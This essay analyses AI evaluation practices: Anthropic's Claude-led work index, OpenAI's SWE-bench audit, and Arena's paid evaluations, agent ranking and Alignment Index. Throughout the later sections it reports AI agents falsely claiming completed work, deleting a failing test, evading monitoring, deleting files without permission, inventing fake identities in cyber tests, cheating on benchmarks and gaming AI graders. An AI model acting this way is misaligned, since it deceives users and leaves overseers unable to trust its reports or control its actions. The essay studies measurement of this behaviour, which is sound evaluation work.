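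Small rating errors could change the figure considerably. Suppose Claude led 15% of the work, and the rating model correctly counted all of it but also wrongly counted 13% of the rest. The index would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13, or 26%. The error rate probably wasn't that high in February, because it would have pushed the index well above 1%, but it could have grown since. As Claude writes more of the code and reports, a rating model may become less accurate at identifying who made the important decisions. Anthropic's figures are reasonable evidence that Claude's role grew, but weak evidence that it led about a quarter of the work. People outside the company could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

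### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench

A company's internal audit can also expose faults in a public benchmark. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and checks their fixes with automated tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after human reviewers had screened its 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

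The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models tended to fail. This kind of audit is good at finding overly strict tests, but it would miss overly lenient ones, which make a problem look easy.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark and may benefit when buyers stop relying on it. But readers don't have to take OpenAI's criticism on trust, as they do Anthropic's index, because the problems and their tests are public. A rival that disagrees can run a rejected solution and show why the test was right to fail it.

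## Arena's paid evaluations and its alignment ranking

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. It became a company in April 2025. The following month it raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). Chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos said the site had "outgrown an academic project". Verdict (2025) reported that the company planned to develop analytics and services for businesses while keeping basic participation free.

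| Date | Event | Valuation | Annual run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raises $100 million | $600 million | – |
| September 2025 | Launches AI Evaluations, its first paid service | – | – |
| December 2025 | – | – | $30 million |
| January 2026 | Raises $150 million | $1.7 billion | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Raises $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

A run rate projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. The June figure means Arena was taking in about $8 million a month, not that it had already earned $100 million.

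### How votes become a product

Customers of AI Evaluations receive detailed analyses of how models perform, based on feedback from Arena's visitors. LMArena (2026) listed software engineering, law, medicine and scientific research among the fields covered. It also named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models, but did not disclose what each paid.

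Sacra reports that AI laboratories pay according to the number of battles. A visitor who asks about a rental contract and picks the better answer gets free use of two models. The same vote can help rank the models publicly, and a paying developer can use it to learn what people want from a legal answer. In another profile of the company, Sacra calls the free site "the production system for its commercial layer".

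Arena does not pay its voters. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), it argues that payment would attract people who vote for the money and so corrupt the leaderboard. The concern is reasonable, but unpaid votes are also cheap. Mercor, which supplies specialist graders, charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour. The graduate students in Arena's founding paper took three to five minutes per comparison. At that pace and Mercor's rates, one judgment would cost between $3 and $17. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

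The votes are also valuable as training data. In October 2026, Arena described using 5 million of them, along with rewards based on written criteria, to further train the image model FLUX.2-dev. The new version reached second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. The training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* relied on an AI judge, so this is better evidence that Arena's data can raise a score on Arena itself. However, the result is for an image model, and the written criteria may account for some of the gain.

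### The conflict of interest

Arena has a financial reason to please the companies it ranks. TechCrunch described it in a headline as *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena claims "structural neutrality" in response. Sacra similarly argues that the paid service would lose its value if laboratories thought they could buy a place on the leaderboard.

That gives Arena a strong reason to avoid any favouritism that outsiders could detect. It is a weaker safeguard for decisions that look technical, such as which adjustments to apply by default or which new categories to open. One such adjustment, style control, moved a model on Compar:IA from 47th place to first. Even a company acting in good faith may find it easier to make choices that its largest customers like.

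Customers can also gain an advantage without Arena favouring them, because a company that buys a detailed analysis of what voters reward can use it to tune the next version of its model. Any lead in the ranking would then come partly from the purchased analysis.

Arena also promotes a product of its own, Max, which is a router (a program that passes each request to one of several models). Arena released a new version in October 2026 and advertised its "frontier performance in Agent Arena", Arena's own ranking of agents, at a 37% lower cost than top models.

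Arena's stated safeguards include open-source ranking code, published rules and a free public leaderboard, and it has released part of its vote data. Since February 2026 it has funded independent research on evaluation, though researchers who depend on its grants may be reluctant to criticise it.

Outsiders can use the code and the released votes to check Arena's calculations, but not whether the votes Arena holds back would lead to the same ranking. They also don't know which models come from paying customers or when each contract began, so they can't compare how Arena treats customers and other developers.

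No public evidence shows that Arena ranks its customers more favourably. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the text leaderboard for 5 to 11 October, the week of the latest funding. Anthropic, which was not among the three companies LMArena named in January, had seven of the top ten places. Google had two, including first place, and Meta had one. OpenAI and xAI, which were among the three, had none. On 22 November, Anthropic also held the first three places in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026).

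These results make a crude system of paying for rank unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller advantage. Anthropic may also be a customer, since the January list gave only examples, and a ten-point favour would go unnoticed in a table like this. The earlier dispute over unequal private testing doesn't settle this either, because it concerned the period before the paid service existed. A better test would compare each developer's rank on Arena and on other voting sites before and after it became a customer, which would require Arena to disclose the dates of its contracts.

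### How Arena ranks agents

In 2026 Arena also began to rank models by methods other than votes between two answers. Its agent ranking uses records of Agent Mode, in which visitors give an AI agent a whole job, such as building a website or analysing a file. The software draws a model at random for each session. Arena (2026) then estimates how much each model changes the outcome:

effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome across all models

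The second average gives each model equal weight. Suppose A succeeds in 70% of its sessions, B in 60% and C in 50%. The average across models is 60%, so A's effect is +10 percentage points. If A handled half of the sessions and B and C a quarter each, the plain average across sessions would be 62.5%. Arena corrects for this imbalance as it does with votes, by giving less weight to sessions with frequently drawn models. It also gives more weight to recent sessions.

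Random assignment lets Arena compare models that never did the same task. One model may get a simple spreadsheet and another a broken website, but over thousands of sessions each should get a similar mix of work. The first published version of the ranking averaged the results for five signals. The last column of the table covers the case where an agent falsely claims to have finished a job and the user believes it.

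| Signal | What counts as a good result | Effect of a convincing false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | Counts as a success |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | May count as a success |
| Steerability | The user accepts a correction | Counts as a success if the claim is about a correction |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few attempts after a failed command | None |
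| Invented tools | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | None |

None of the five signals would detect the false claim, and some would reward it. Users often have little chance of noticing it, because Agent Mode wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session in the week Arena analysed.

Two of the signals also lose some of the benefit of random assignment, because they count only sessions in which something went wrong. Suppose a careful model makes mistakes on ten hard jobs and fixes five after the user complains. A careless model makes the same ten mistakes and also fixes five, but it makes another 30 mistakes on easy jobs and fixes 27 of them. The careless model corrects 80% of its mistakes, compared with 50% for the careful model, although it made four times as many.

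### The alignment ranking and its judge

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, the same day as its $200 million funding. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and is meant to measure how well models act as people intend. According to UA.News, it covers unauthorised actions, false attribution of facts or statements to a source, and false claims that a task is complete. Arena's examples include agents that deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

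The launch summary doesn't explain how Arena detects or scores these failures, or who judges them. Software almost certainly reads most of the sessions, since people would need 7,500 hours to read them all at five minutes each. The sessions come from agents, so the index may also use the random assignment described above.

Some failures are much easier to establish than others. If an agent says it ran a test, a judge can look for the command in the session's record. To detect a false attribution, the judge has to compare the agent's claim with the source. Whether an action was unauthorised depends on what the user had allowed, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "tidy up this folder" permits deleting files.

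Even an accurate judge produces many false positives when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's sessions contain a failure, and the judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 1.8% of all sessions and wrongly flag 0.98%, so about 35% of its flags would be wrong. If a second model failed equally often but the judge wrongly flagged 2% of its sessions without failures, perhaps because that model described its work less clearly, its reported failure rate would be 3.8% instead of 2.8%.

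In a September 2026 study, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did. Choosing between answers is a different task from spotting misconduct, but the same bias could make a judge more lenient towards models from its own family. NIST used software to look for cheating in records of its agent tests and had people confirm each reported case, but warned that the software might have missed some. To measure how often the index's judge flags misconduct wrongly or misses it, people would have to read a random sample of sessions, including ones the judge had not flagged.

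### Ordinary sessions and fixed tests

IT之家 reports that Arena argues a fixed test stops working once a model recognises it, and that the world needs a neutral party to check how models behave in real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is. Ordinary sessions reduce this problem because the requests come from people who want the work done, but a model could still learn to recognise Agent Mode from its tools and instructions.

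An independent study for the research group Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), supports the idea that real sessions can reveal misconduct. Of the 8,600 coding sessions Zhang examined, about 2% contained severe overstatements of success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted a test that kept failing. The user could have discovered this only by reading the agent's reasoning or comparing the files. Unlike Arena's agent ranking, the study did not assign models at random, so Zhang warned against using it to compare them.

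The index has enough data for rough comparisons between models with failure rates of around 2%. If Arena divided the 90,000 sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. A model that failed in 2% of its sessions would have about 67 failures, and the margin of error on its rate would be half a percentage point. Arena could distinguish it from a model with a 3% failure rate, but not reliably from one with a 1.5% rate.

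The index would usually miss rarer failures. If a model did something disastrous in one session out of 10,000, its 3,300 sessions would have about a 72% chance of containing no example. A service with a million sessions a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

Ordinary users also seldom create the situations that worry safety researchers most. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of about 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, a kind of task few Arena visitors would give an agent. One agent invented online identities to persuade someone to approve malicious code, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents created fake identities during UK cyber tests*. The institute had given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe public products.

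The harm an agent can do on Arena also changes over time. On 27 October, almost three weeks after the index appeared, Arena let users connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can now do damage in a user's accounts, a risk that could hardly have been tested in the sessions behind the first ranking.

A fixed test can put every model in the same tempting situation. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often agents take shortcuts such as copying someone else's work or using a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Models evidently still misbehave in fixed tests, though the rates might be higher if none of them suspected a test.

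CheatBench's results also differ from Arena's. Arena listed Grok 4.7 among its highest-scoring models for alignment, but Grok had the highest published cheating rate on CheatBench. This doesn't mean that Arena favoured xAI, because the article doesn't say which version of Grok cheated so often, and a model could behave well in everyday work but cheat when a hard task has a shortcut. A buyer who wants an agent for routine documents might learn more from Arena, while one who plans to leave an agent unsupervised on difficult work should pay more attention to CheatBench.

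### Whether a low rate shows alignment

The name "Alignment Index" suggests more than the index measures. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that people often use "misalignment" for both ordinary errors and cases where a model conceals information or exploits a loophole to reach a goal. An agent that credits a quotation to the wrong author may have made a mistake, but one that claims to have done a check it skipped has misled the user, whatever the cause. If a single score combines the two, a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate without becoming more honest.

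A low rate on the index means that the judge seldom found these failures in ordinary work on Arena. It is weak evidence of how a model would act with more power, under pressure or when it expected nobody to check. The index may also become less informative as developers train their models to do well on it. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was "pretty misaligned" and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one blogger's assessment of a model newer than the first ranking, but a model with this skill could score well with an AI judge while still doing things its users had not asked for.
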